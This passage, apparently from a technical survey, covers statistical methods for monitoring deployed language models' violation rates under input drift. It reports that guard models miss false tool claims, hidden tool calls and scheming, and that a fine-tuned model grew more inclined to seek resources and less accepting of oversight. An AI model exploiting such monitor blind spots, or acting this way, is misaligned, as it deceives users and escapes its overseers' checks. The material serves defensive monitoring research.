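The weekly figures cannot separate the effects of input drift from those of model changes, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the same weeks. They are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that inputs alone can change violation rates a lot. Chance will also have added to the variation. GPT-5.2's sample of about 200,000 conversations covers a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in a typical week, and in some weeks not at all.

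An operator could remove the confounding by having today's model, under today's system prompt, answer prefixes from every week. Any remaining trend, beyond chance, would come from the conversations. From their weekly data, Williams and colleagues conclude only that forecasts should probably use the most recent traffic instead of a long window.

### Replies that depend on tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model searches the web or edits files, because the web and the files have changed since. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues worked on this problem using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool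 calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

To test how realistic these sessions were, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6 percent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 answered its own earlier sessions in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones.

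The recorded session is most useful when the model repeats its original tool calls, because the simulator can then return the recorded results. That should make the approach easier to use for input drift than for forecasting a new model, which may make quite different calls. Returning recorded results would also reproduce the failed calls and lost connections in the log. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulation without them might make a commitment to honest tool use look safer than it is.

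### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

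This is also an experiment on input drift, because the models and graders were the same in both cases, while the conversations came from different people and were two to three years apart. The average loss of accuracy is small considering how much chatbot use changed in that time, but accuracy fell much more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where WildChat fails. About 67 percent of the conversations sampled had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting. Six of the tracked behaviours, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, are closely tied to agentic use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Yet the average error across all eight misalignment behaviours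 tracked, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. The two figures are consistent only if that average damps extreme values, so the 37-fold gap probably comes from a few very bad predictions.

A commitment can appear stable across years of drift only because the test conversations rarely include situations where it applies. WildChat users had no agents to supervise, so their conversations give little information about a commitment that applies mostly to agents.

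Auditors and most operators also cannot read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could read when they checked for misalignment. Williams and colleagues found that the average error on WildChat for these behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This is unsurprising, since a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

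### Reweighting old results

Measuring every commitment this way takes a lot of grading. Checking 200,000 replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour requires four million verdicts. Reweighting instead reuses graded replies from the reference period and weights each one to reflect the new mix of slices. It would have predicted the rise in flattery in the worked example.

Let p_s be a slice's share of the old graded sample and q_s its share of current traffic. Each old reply i from slice s gets the weight w_i = q_s / p_s. If y_i is 1 when the reply broke the commitment and 0 when it did not, the estimate is

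r_c(new) ≈ Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i.

This is the same as multiplying each slice's old violation rate by its new share of traffic and adding the results. The operator has to label the new conversations by slice but does not have to judge any new replies.

The choice of slices matters because almost no two conversations are identical, so weights based on the full text would have almost nothing to match. *Mandoline* (2021) has users write slicing functions, which are short programs or rules that assign each example to groups. It then compares the old and new data only by group, since the two datasets share groups far more often than exact text. The quality of the slices therefore limits the accuracy of the estimate.

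A language model could label and grade cheaply but less reliably than an expert. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) combines a small set of trusted labels with cheap signals on a larger set. Stripped to a single signal, its correction has the form

estimate = average trusted label − β × (average signal on the labelled set − average signal on the larger set).

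Suppose experts find violations in 5 percent of the replies they read. A cheap grader flags 6 percent of those replies but 8 percent of the larger set, which suggests that the experts' sample happened to have a lower violation rate. If β, which reflects how closely the grader's flags track the experts' judgments, is 0.5, the estimate becomes 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 6 percent. The same paper extends the correction to a new mix of inputs by weighting both sets.

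Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the variance depends on the squares of the weights. A support conversation with a weight of 11 in the average has a weight of 121 in the variance.

For a slice that the old tests lacked, p_s is zero, so the weight q_s / p_s is undefined. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* requires that every profile in deployment also occur in the test data. In practice the formula still produces an estimate with no visible error, because the slice has no old replies to weight and drops out. Dividing by the total weight then amounts to assuming that the new slice behaves like the average of the others.

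Say an operator connects a chatbot to email, and conversations that use it grow to 10 percent of traffic. In the remaining 90 percent, the model makes false claims about its tools in 0.55 percent of replies, and the reweighted estimate for all traffic is also 0.55 percent. If the model makes false claims in 5 percent of the email conversations, the true rate is

0.9 × 0.55% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 1.0%,

nearly double the estimate. The old results alone cannot rule out any rate between about 0.5 percent (if the model never makes a false claim in email conversations) and 10.5 percent (if it always does).

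The sensible approach is to reweight old results for slices that the reference sample covers well and grade new replies for the rest. With 200 graded email conversations, a rate of 5 percent would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Because email is a tenth of traffic, that adds only 0.15 points of uncertainty to the overall rate, compared with a range of ten points without these grades. Grading a smaller random sample from the familiar slices would check whether the rates inside them have moved.

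### Dividing a change between several shifts

Once an operator has measured a rise, the next task is to find out which change in the traffic caused it. This is difficult when several things changed at once. In the worked example, support conversations grew from 2 to 22 percent of traffic while the share of long ones among them grew from one in six to half. Taking the two changes separately gives these rates of flattery:

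| What changes | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36% |
| Only the mix of topics | 1.12% |
| Only the length of support conversations | 0.40% |
| Both | 1.56% |

The mix of topics accounts for 0.76 points of the rise if it changes first and 1.16 if it changes second, and length accounts for the rest. The earlier split into mix and within-slice effects also depended on the order. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players, avoids having to choose an order by averaging over the possible ones. It assigns 0.96 points to the mix and 0.24 to length.

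For more than two shifts, the contribution of shift d is

φ_d = average over all orders of [rate after d changes − rate just before d changes].

A shift that never affects the rate gets a value of zero, however large it is, and a shift that lowers the rate gets a negative value. A drift detector's alarm has neither property. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of shifts. Ten shifts have 1,024 possible combinations, so larger problems need approximations.

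*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to changes in a model's performance. It estimates the rate for each combination by reweighting old data, which again requires that the old data cover the new cases. In one trial, the researchers took a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and moved it from hospitals in the American Midwest to hospitals in the South. Its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise to the shift in patients' ages. The researchers had created part of that shift by removing older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should account for some of the rise. Retraining the model with added data on older patients reduced the fall in performance by 36.6 percent.

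The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Zhang and colleagues show that the data alone may not determine the graph, because two different graphs can produce the same loss of performance but require different attributions. An operator might know that distress makes people write longer conversations, and so treat length as dependent on topic. For most pairs of labels, such as urgency and formality, it is not obvious which influences the other, if either does. All the trials on real data used classifiers on hospital records or images.

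### Subgroups that explain a change

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree, which sorts data through yes-or-no questions, instead of a causal graph. Each factor is the share of cases reaching a question for which the answer is yes, such as the proportion of loan applicants in work, or the proportion of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. The method replaces the old shares with the new ones in every combination and calculates each factor's Shapley value.

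These shares are conditional, meaning that each one applies within the group that reaches its branch. For example, the share of long conversations among support conversations can change without altering the share of support conversations in the traffic. Using slice shares directly would be a problem because they have to add up to 100 percent, so one slice can grow only if others shrink, and the result would depend on which ones.

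In one example, a model of public health coverage in the United States predicted coverage for 29 percent of people in one data set and 35 percent in another. ShapShift attributed 4.2 points of the 6-point rise to a fall in the proportion of disabled people who lived in Alaska, from 78 to 29 percent.

For models that are not trees, Bewley and colleagues grow a small tree to approximate the model and add a term for what the tree leaves unexplained. Over 250 shifts in US census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 percent. This term comes from changes in the average prediction within the tree's final groups, so it corresponds to the within-slice effect. If the term is large when an operator's model has not changed, the groups are too coarse.

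ShapShift explains a change in a model's average prediction, not in its errors. To apply it to a commitment, an operator would replace the prediction with a grader's verdict of 0 or 1, whose average is the violation rate. Bewley and colleagues say the method would work for the average of any single number calculated from the data. But they tested it only on tabular data, and it cannot take text directly because its tree splits the data on named features. Labels such as ProxyDrift's urgency, topic and language could serve as those features.

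The tree may also split on a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. If people in distress tend to write at night, the tree could split on the hour instead of the topic. Changing one feature of a prompt and generating a new reply, as the spam test did with hyperlinks, would expose the mistake.

### Faults that look like new users

All these attributions depend on the recorded inputs being accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, and more of them then cancel. It also falls if a database fault records zero activity for half the users, but the fault doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel.

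Reweighting uses only the recorded values, so it treats a real change in listening habits and a database fault the same way. When habits had really changed, its estimates of the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, had an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. With the database fault, its average error was 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change.

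Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault instead. They use the system's records, such as a flag for a failed database lookup, to find out which fault occurred and how often. They then damage the old, labelled data in the same way and at the same rate, reweight it using only fields the fault has not touched, and run the model on it. To find what a repair would gain, they repeat the test with only that fault removed and take the difference between the two results.

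Across twelve public data sets with missing values, the combined method's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

In a simulated twelve-week run at the music service, the size of a fault was a poor predictor of its harm. In the sixth week, a lookup of user profiles was failing for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped. A change in how the system recorded payment types did more damage. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week that none of the planted faults had caused. All of these tests used tabular data and known faults that the researchers had introduced.

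Chatbots have similar faults. Suppose a company's assistant answers from retrieved documents, and the document search starts to return nothing for 30 percent of requests. Many more conversations now have no documents. In the old sample, such conversations were mostly small talk, in which the assistant rarely invented anything. Reweighting that sample would therefore predict fewer fabricated answers, even though the assistant now has to answer detailed questions without documents.

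To adapt Leest and colleagues' test, the operator would take old conversations in which the search had worked, delete the documents from 30 percent of them, and have the deployed model answer again. Grading those replies alongside replies to the intact versions would show how many fabrications the missing documents add, which other commitments they affect, and how much of the damage a working search would undo.

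## Monitoring many commitments over time

An operator can estimate each commitment's violation rate for one period by grading a sample of replies. If the operator repeats this every week for a hundred commitments, some rates will seem to rise by chance, and engineers who keep chasing false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but they also hide real rises, especially for commitments that the model rarely breaks.

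### How many replies one commitment needs

Suppose a grader finds no violations in n replies. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n.

A sample of 3,000 replies with no failures therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. An operator would need 60,000 replies with no failures to show that a model fails to refer people in crisis in fewer than 0.005 percent of replies, the starting rate in the earlier example. The same limit applied when Leong tested a detector for false alarms. The detector raised none in 40 streams of ordinary prompts, but by a slightly more cautious formula its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 8.8 percent.

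To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, the operator needs in each window

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. In the earlier worked example, flattery rose from 0.36 to 1.12 percent. Detecting that takes about 2,000 replies per window, which would contain about 7 violations before the drift and 22 after it.

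Smaller rises are much harder to detect. Detecting a doubling of a low rate p takes about 24/p replies per window, which is 6,500 for flattery and about 470,000 for missed crisis referrals.

These figures assume that the replies are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calculates that telling 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The study asked most of its questions in six wordings, and the similarity between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Many replies from one conversation, or from one very active user, could have the same effect on a sample of traffic. Tripling the variance would raise the 2,000 replies needed for flattery to 6,000. An operator can allow for this by resampling whole users or conversations when estimating uncertainty, as the study did with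 whole questions.

Adding questions also improved precision more than a better grader would have, because random inconsistency in the grading accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. A larger sample does not fix a grader's systematic mistakes, however.

### Testing a hundred commitments at once

Testing each of a hundred commitments at the 5 percent level will produce about five false alarms per window, or 260 a year with weekly checks, if none of their rates have changed. Combining all the commitments into one score would avoid this, but a change in only a few of them would barely move the score.

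An overall score can hide large changes in specific behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it with 282 questions on seven dimensions of behaviour. The study changed the model and kept the prompts fixed. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, and by about 16 points on questions about accepting human oversight, although the oversight result was borderline.

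With the Bonferroni correction, each of a hundred commitments needs a p-value below 0.05/100, or 0.0005, to be flagged. This raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.48 and the sample for flattery from 2,000 to about 4,700 replies. An operator who applied the correction but graded only 2,000 replies would detect the tripling of flattery 25 percent of the time. Because graders judge every reply against every commitment, the larger sample also raises the number of verdicts per window from 200,000 to about 470,000.

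In return, the chance of any false alarm in a window is at most 5 percent, regardless of how the commitments are related. Some operators don't need such a strict guarantee. If checking an alarm takes an hour, one false alarm in every ten alarms may be acceptable.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator sorts the hundred p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

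k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/100.

The k commitments with the smallest p-values then trigger alarms. If eight p-values are just below 0.004, all eight commitments trigger alarms, although none would pass the Bonferroni threshold. This suits input drift, since one change in traffic can affect many commitments. But if only flattery has risen, the procedure is barely more lenient than Bonferroni.

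The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Tests of different commitments can err in opposite directions. For example, a sample that happens to contain too many support conversations will tend to overstate flattery and understate false claims about tool use. A safer version for 100 tests divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, but this loses most of the procedure's advantage.

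The operator could also divide the 5 percent unevenly. For example, they could use the table of slices against commitments to find the ten commitments most exposed to the new traffic, and give those ten half of the 5 percent. The operator must fix the division before seeing any verdicts, or chance results will influence it.

| Method | Replies per window to detect the rise in flattery |
|---|---|
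| No correction | 2,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if ten commitments have risen as much as flattery | 3,500 |
| Uneven Bonferroni, with flattery among the ten favoured commitments | 3,800 |
| Bonferroni | 4,700 |
| Uneven Bonferroni, with flattery among the other ninety | 5,100 |

Whichever method flags a commitment, the first estimate of the rise will probably be too high, because the commitments that seem to have changed most do so partly by chance. When the self-interest test in the fine-tuning study was repeated with new questions, the measured fall was 12 points instead of 18. An operator should therefore grade new replies before deciding how serious a rise is.

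The study also checked its false-alarm rate by asking each version of a model every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of 40 cases, as expected at the 5 percent level. An operator could split the reference sample in half at random and run all hundred tests on the two halves. Many more than five alarms, without a correction for multiple testing, would suggest a fault in the monitoring, such as replies that are not independent.

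### Bounds that hold at every moment

So far the operator has chosen a sample size and checked once. In practice verdicts arrive every day, and an operator who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually see a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream whose true average never changed. A standard lower bound with a 10 percent error rate kept to that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they rechecked as data arrived. Dividing the 10 percent among all the checks brought the error rate back under control, but made the bound needlessly loose because it ignored the overlap between successive samples.

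Their solution uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. One way to build it is through imaginary bets. To test whether a violation rate exceeds some value r, the operator starts with a wealth of 1 and after each reply multiplies it by

1 + λ(y − r),

where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The operator must choose the stake λ before seeing the verdict. If the true rate is r or lower, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore check after every reply without raising the false-alarm rate.

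Suppose 36 of 10,000 graded reference replies contain flattery. The measured rate is 0.36 percent, and its 97.5 percent upper bound is about 0.50 percent. The operator bets that the new rate is above 0.50 percent, with a stake of about 1.25. Each violation then multiplies the operator's wealth by 2.24, and each clean reply multiplies it by 0.994. If the true rate is 0.50 percent, the expected wealth stays constant. If it is 1.12 percent, the wealth reaches 40 after about 1,300 replies on average. The chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 2.5 percent when the true rate is no higher than 0.50 percent. With a Bonferroni correction for a hundred commitments, detection takes about 5,100 replies. Both figures are best cases, because the stake is ideal only if the new rate is exactly 1.12 percent, and a real monitor has to learn its stake from the replies.

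The lower bound on the current rate is the highest r that the bets have ruled out so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

lower bound on the current rate > upper bound on the reference rate + tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, which is 5 percent in the example.

Ignoring uncertainty in the reference rate can increase false alarms. Leong simulated a betting test on safety-classifier scores. The test raised a false alarm in at most 0.8 percent of streams when it used the true reference average, and in up to 4.5 percent when it used an estimate from 500 scores as if it were exact.

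An operator decides which shifts count as harmful by setting the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, distorted the digits in several ways, and set the tolerance at a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only sliding the digits sideways consistently triggered an alarm, although it looked like the mildest distortion to a person.

A tolerance of 10 points would be useless for a commitment that the model breaks in 0.36 percent of replies. The method also allows a relative tolerance, which multiplies the reference bound. For flattery, a relative tolerance of 50 percent would put the threshold at 0.75 percent. An operator might accept a 50 percent tolerance for replies in the wrong language but allow no increase in missed crisis referrals.

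The reference bound applies only to the configuration that produced the reference replies. In the fine-tuning study, a version of Qwen trained on data that was 75 percent harmful gave aligned answers about self-interest almost as often as a version trained on correct advice when both could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. An operator who shortens a model's reasoning should therefore collect a new reference sample.

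### Betting tests on language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to detect changes in a model's behaviour. The same prompts go to an original model and an updated one, and an automatic scorer rates both replies. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet that the two sets of ratings differ. For the toxicity tests, the researchers made the updated models by removing the safety training from Llama 3 and two other open models. Even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80 percent of changes within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 percent.

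To allow a tolerance ε, the researchers divide each bet's payoff by exp(ε), where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the two sets of scores. They chose one value of ε by measuring how far toxicity scores moved when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as the randomness of its word choice. An operator monitoring traffic could similarly set ε by measuring the distance between scores from two ordinary weeks.

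However, the distance does not show whether behaviour has improved or worsened. In a translation trial, the test raised an alarm after only 100 samples in nearly every run because the second model translated much better than the first. To monitor a commitment, an operator would want a test that responds only when the violation rate rises. Richter and colleagues also leave open how to set tolerances for several behaviours at once.

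### Detecting a late change quickly

Traffic keeps changing, so a single rate may not describe all the replies since launch. For this case, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which tracks the average rate since monitoring began. But after a long period of low rates, that average changes slowly. If flattery stays at 0.36 percent for 100,000 graded replies and then jumps to 1.12 percent, the average passes 0.50 percent only after another 22,600 replies, and proving that it has passed takes even longer.

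*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) avoids the growing delay by computing a second set of bounds at every step, working backwards from the newest observation. To detect only harmful changes, the method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the recent rate exceeds the upper bound on the earlier one. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the expected delay stays limited however long the model had been running before the change.

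The method occasionally raises a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas guarantee that the average wait before one is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 observations, where α is the error rate of each set of bounds, but they do not limit the chance of ever raising one. With α at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a single commitment would have at most about one false alarm per million replies, but a hundred commitments together could have one every 10,000. Making α a hundred times smaller would bring the combined rate back to at most about one per million. It would lengthen the detection delay by only about a third, since the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

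The size of the rise matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the delay. Shekhar and Ramdas tested the method on a simple classifier whose error rose by about 16 points, whereas flattery in the worked example rises by less than one point.

### Replacing verdicts with predicted errors

Risk tracking needs a verdict on every reply it counts. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) remove this requirement by training a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs alone. They use labelled reference data to set one cutoff for what counts as a high error and another for the predicted error at which they flag a case. They choose the pair of cutoffs that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below 20 percent of all flags.

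In deployment the method needs only the share of inputs that the predictor flags:

lower bound on the share of high errors = share flagged now − share falsely flagged in the reference data − allowance for chance.

The second term depends on the assumption that false flags do not make up a larger share of traffic after the drift. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in about half of the shifts they tested. In the other half, the share often rose by less than one percentage point.

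The new method didn't need accurate error predictors. On four tabular data sets with artificial shifts, the predictors explained only about 10 to 26 percent of the variance in the errors, but the method detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 67 percent of harmful shifts, with 41 percent of alarms false. On census data from other American states and later years, the new method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, with 2 percent of alarms false, while putting the predicted errors directly into the test detected only 1 percent.

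An excess of one percentage point is small when a model makes many errors but very large when the violation is rare. Suppose a predictor of flattery flags 0.30 percent of reference conversations, 0.24 percent correctly and 0.06 percent falsely. After a drift, it flags 1.30 percent. Subtracting the old false flags suggests that at least 1.24 percent of conversations contain flattery. But if false flags have risen by one point, correct flags are still at 0.24 percent. This could easily happen when more conversations involve emotional support, since the predictor may have learned to flag distress in general.

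The 20 percent limit on false flags may also be impossible to meet, because a language model's replies to the same prompt vary. In the worked example, the model goes along with a false belief in 13 percent of the support conversations where one comes up. If a predictor flagged exactly the conversations where a false belief comes up, 87 percent of its flags would still be false. The method would need prompts on which the model breaks the rule at least 80 percent of the time. Letting the predictor read the reply too would remove this obstacle, but the predictor would then be a lightweight grader.

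### Monitoring safety-classifier scores

Many operators already run a safety classifier on their traffic, and its scores could replace verdicts on some commitments. Leong's detector caught 86.8 percent of constructed shifts in such scores overall, but it behaved quite differently from one classifier to another.

The same calibration procedure gave false-alarm rates from 2 percent for one classifier to 9.5 percent for another. Each threshold came from only 50 streams, which is far too few for monitoring a hundred commitments with a Bonferroni correction, because each unchanged commitment should then trigger a false alarm in only one stream out of 2,000.

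Detection speed depended on both the classifier and the shift. With paraphrased harmful prompts, the detector needed about 28 prompts on average when it monitored one classifier's scores and 86 when it monitored another's. With known jailbreaks, it needed 24 and 28 for the same two classifiers. An operator therefore cannot assume that a delay measured for one commitment will apply to the others.

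Leong measured a 5.4-fold rise in false alarms on mixed traffic, though for only one classifier, and creative writing was the main cause. The classifier scored 62 percent of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed those, the rest had an unusual pattern of scores. At the higher false-alarm rate, a hundred monitors would produce about 23 false alarms per stream. Recalibrating lowered the rate to 2.6 percent, so an operator should include every ordinary use of the product in the calibration data.

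After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt by reweighting 300 old labelled prompts to resemble the new ones. A simple classifier estimated each weight, the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), from embeddings with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. For three of the four safety classifiers, this weighting classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it estimated that every old prompt was extremely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the reweighting had no effect, and the system gave no warning of this.

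Some of this separation was overfitting. In a check on one safety classifier with no shift, the weighting classifier told two random halves of the same data apart with 94 percent accuracy on its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions prevented the collapse for both larger safety classifiers, but compressing them to 128 did not.

An operator who reweights graded replies using embeddings could run into the same problem. With equal weights, the estimate for every commitment is its old violation rate, so the estimate for flattery would stay at 0.36 percent when the true rate had tripled. Weights based on a few slices are less likely to fail this way. With either method, the operator should check the weights before trusting the estimate, because near-equal weights after a large drift suggest that the reweighting has failed.

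## How graders and guard models fail on unfamiliar inputs

The graders that count violations and the guard models (safety classifiers) that many operators run on their traffic receive the same drifting conversations as the deployed model. The deployed model may therefore start breaking a commitment more often at the same time as the grader starts to miss more violations.

### How falling recall hides a rise in violations

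A grader's recall is the share of real violations that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant replies that it flags by mistake. With a true violation rate r, recall s and false-alarm rate f,

share flagged = s × r + f × (1 − r).

In the earlier worked example, the rate of flattery rose from 0.36 to 1.12 percent. Suppose the grader has a recall of 90 percent on the reference traffic and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Before the drift it flags

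0.9 × 0.36% + 0.1% × 99.64% ≈ 0.42%

of replies. If its recall falls to 30 percent on the new traffic, it flags

0.3 × 1.12% + 0.1% × 98.88% ≈ 0.43%.

Violations have tripled and the measured rate has barely moved.

Recall can fall this way through a mix effect, even if the grader gets no worse at any one kind of conversation. Suppose it catches 90 percent of flattery in coding and general conversations but only 20 percent in emotional support. Before the drift, support accounts for 0.08 of the 0.36 points of flattery, so overall recall is 74 percent. Afterwards, support accounts for 0.88 of the 1.12 points, and overall recall is 35 percent. An operator who had validated the grader on the reference sample would have seen only the 74 percent.

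It is just as easy to make the opposite error and see a decline that hasn't happened. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, a commitment the model keeps as well as before will appear to have worsened by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the real rise in flattery.

### Guard models and failures missing from their training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how far recall falls on unfamiliar failures. Developers have trained existing guard models on so much safety data that failures absent from it are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own guard models on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that excluded seven kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD.

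Four of the held-out sets have unfamiliar prompts. They contain jailbreaks, false claims about missing or failed tools, tool calls hidden from the user, and insecure code. Three others pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies. One has scheming replies, where the model's visible reasoning contains a harmful plan. Another has extremely sycophantic replies, and the third has "controlling" replies, which subtly steer users towards choices that harm them. An eighth set contains 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

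Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations, and kept it there for every other set. They then added detectors of unfamiliar conversations to the guard:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

One detector used perplexity, measured by a language model trained on safe conversations. Another used the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations inside the guard and those of safe training conversations. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures played no part in the tuning. These are the results for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model:

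| Share flagged | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
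| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the above** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe set. Over the seven held-out sets alone, both detectors together raised recall from 31.3 to 39.2 percent.

The guard was nearly useless for detecting dishonesty about tool use. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says it has created the playlist. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the guard learned to classify tool calls as safe. An operator who relied on it would see almost no false claims about tools flagged, however many the assistant made.

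On the sets with unfamiliar prompts, which are the closest to input drift, nearly all the improvement came from jailbreaks. On the other three, average recall was 1.1 percent for the guard alone and 1.2 percent with both detectors. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence after an ordinary exchange hardly changes it. Extreme flattery tends to use unusual wording throughout, which makes it easier to detect.

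A looser threshold would have raised the guard's recall almost as much as the detectors did. When the guard alone was allowed to flag 2 percent of familiar safe conversations instead of 1 percent, its average recall rose to 44.1 percent. Using a larger guard was less efficient than adding detectors. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7 percent, slightly more than a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector.

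More varied training data improved detection of only some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained one guard on six of the seven held-out kinds and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they combined the detections of six guards, each trained on only one extra kind. Recall on scheming was 82 percent for the single guard and 58 percent for the six combined. Recall on sycophancy was the same for both, and on jailbreaks the single guard did worse, with 61 percent against 69 percent.

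### What an unfamiliar conversation reveals

Flagging whatever is unusual can cause many false alarms. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged almost all of MOOD's Swahili conversations, though none were harmful. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms to 7.6 percent and left average recall unchanged, but someone first has to read the flagged conversations and confirm that they are harmless. Because MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, it can't show whether the 20 examples would make real violations in Swahili look familiar to the detector too. It also can't show whether the guard scored perfectly on Swahili because it correctly classified the conversations as harmless or because it can't flag anything in that language.

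Even when the detectors raise recall, they do not show which commitment was broken. The combined score is a single number, and a jailbreak, a sycophantic reply or a harmless joke in Swahili can each push it over the threshold. The guard contributes only a probability that the conversation is unsafe. The operator gets a better list of conversations to read, but still has to compare each one with the rules.

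The list of flagged conversations is still useful for choosing what to measure. An operator who finds thirty false claims about tools in a hundred flagged conversations has reason to measure how often such claims occur in a random sample.

### Commitments that are harder to grade

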